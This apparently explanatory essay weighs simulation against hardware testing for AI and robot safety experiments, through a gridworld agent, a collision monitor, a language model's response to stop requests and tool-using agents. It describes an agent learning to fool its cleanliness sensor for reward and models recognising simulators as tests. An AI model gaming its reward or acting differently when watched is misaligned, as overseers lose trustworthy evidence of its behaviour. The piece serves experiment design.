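A gridworld is a simulated board on which an agent moves one square at a time. Suppose a cleaning agent earns a point for every square its sensor shows as clean, and one square contains a switch that turns the sensor's view white. The researcher wants to know whether a learning algorithm will find the switch even though cleaning also earns points.

The procedure stops at the second question because the claim is about learning under a flawed reward, and the switch works exactly as the board's rules specify. A wheeled robot on a tiled floor would add wheel slip and slow resets, which are irrelevant to the claim.

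If the researcher instead wanted to show that a real robot could fool its own dirt sensor, software alone would not be enough. Someone would have to check that a physical sensor can be fooled that way. They could do this by covering the sensor with a cloth, without training anything on hardware.

Some researchers would object that a gridworld contains only the loopholes its rules create. Anyone looking for unforeseen tricks, like the evolved circuits that picked up radio signals, has a good reason to let the algorithm learn on a physical rig. Such a search can reveal new kinds of failure, but it is a poor way to measure how often a known kind occurs.

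### A collision monitor on a mobile robot

Suppose a monitor stops a robot when a depth sensor detects an obstacle within 40 cm. The robot moves at 0.5 m/s, the stop takes effect after 0.2 s, and the brakes slow it by 1 m/s². It travels 10 cm before braking and 12.5 cm while braking, so it stops 17.5 cm from the obstacle.

The claim still depends on all three channels. If the sensor places the obstacle 5 cm too far away and the delay sometimes reaches 0.4 s, the margin falls to 2.5 cm. A slippery floor that reduced braking by a fifth would then cause a collision. Calibration alone can't settle a case this close, particularly since the camera car's modular system failed because of its obstacle detection.

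This experiment should include at least a brief hardware phase. The team can mount the target system's sensor and computer on a small car and drive it at foam blocks of different colours and shapes, including shiny and dark ones. They should measure braking distance on the target robot itself, with a full load and nobody nearby. They can then use the results to calibrate a simulator for the thousands of layouts that would take too long to build.

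A team with a slower robot and a metre to spare could reasonably skip the rig. A team that will soon run supervised trials on the target robot could also skip it, because the money may be better spent on those trials. Others would still want to use the small car first, since it can fail many times in front of a foam block before anyone risks the expensive robot.

### A language model's response to a stop request

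A claim that a model will agree to stop when someone asks is about the model's choice, so the team can test this in software if the simulated messages and images are close enough to what the robot would supply. Photographs from the target system's camera help make the simulated images close enough.

Whether the robot stops promptly depends on delays as well as on whether the model complies. If the model reads new messages only between decisions and each decision takes eight seconds, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s could travel 4 m before the model receives the request to stop. A simulator with a running clock can reveal this delay, but the time from the command to standstill has to be measured on the target robot.

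Researchers who expect models to recognise simulators as tests would want physical trials even for the first claim. The evidence so far doesn't show that using a rig keeps models from recognising a test, so a large physical study seems premature. A few trials are easier to defend, because they would be enough to reveal a complete change in the model's behaviour.

### A tool-using agent with no body

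An agent that reads email, runs code and changes files has no sensors or motors, so a robot would be irrelevant. The experiment needs realistic software. If a mock email service always answers at once, the experiment may miss failures such as the agent sending the same payment twice after a request times out.

Software tests need containment too. Singh and colleagues warn that a login credential or network connection can let a test reach beyond its simulated task.

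The exception is an agent whose tools control a physical device, such as a door lock or a laboratory heater. The team can still study the agent's choices in software, but it needs the device to find out whether an "off" command turns the heater off. Few researchers would argue for a robot here, but they might well disagree about using live services, which are more realistic than copies and harder to contain.

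### How much to fear what nobody modelled

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what simulators leave out without researchers knowing. *Software Engineering for Robotics* (2024), a report from a 2023 workshop, calls field testing the gold standard and says that faults still appear in the field after extensive simulation. *RoboBugBench* cites evidence that even low-fidelity simulation can reveal most real navigation bugs, but it hasn't measured whether its own results hold on hardware.

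A simulator may be able to reproduce a bug that nobody would have thought to simulate. Making the simulator more faithful doesn't fully solve this problem. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a review of software testing in robotics, describes matching the real world as costly and often infeasible.

Two sensible researchers can reach opposite decisions if they disagree about how likely the simulator is to omit a serious problem. Suppose a hardware rig costs $3,000, would reveal half of the serious problems that the simulator omits, and would save $100,000 each time it did. Ignoring false alarms, the expected savings exceed the cost if the chance of such a problem is above 6%. A researcher who puts the chance at 2% should stay in software, and one who puts it at 20% should build the rig.

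A laboratory can better estimate this chance by recording how often hardware has overturned its simulated conclusions. Three reversals in 20 earlier projects would suggest a chance of about 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 38%. That range is wide enough that a researcher could still argue against spending the $3,000.
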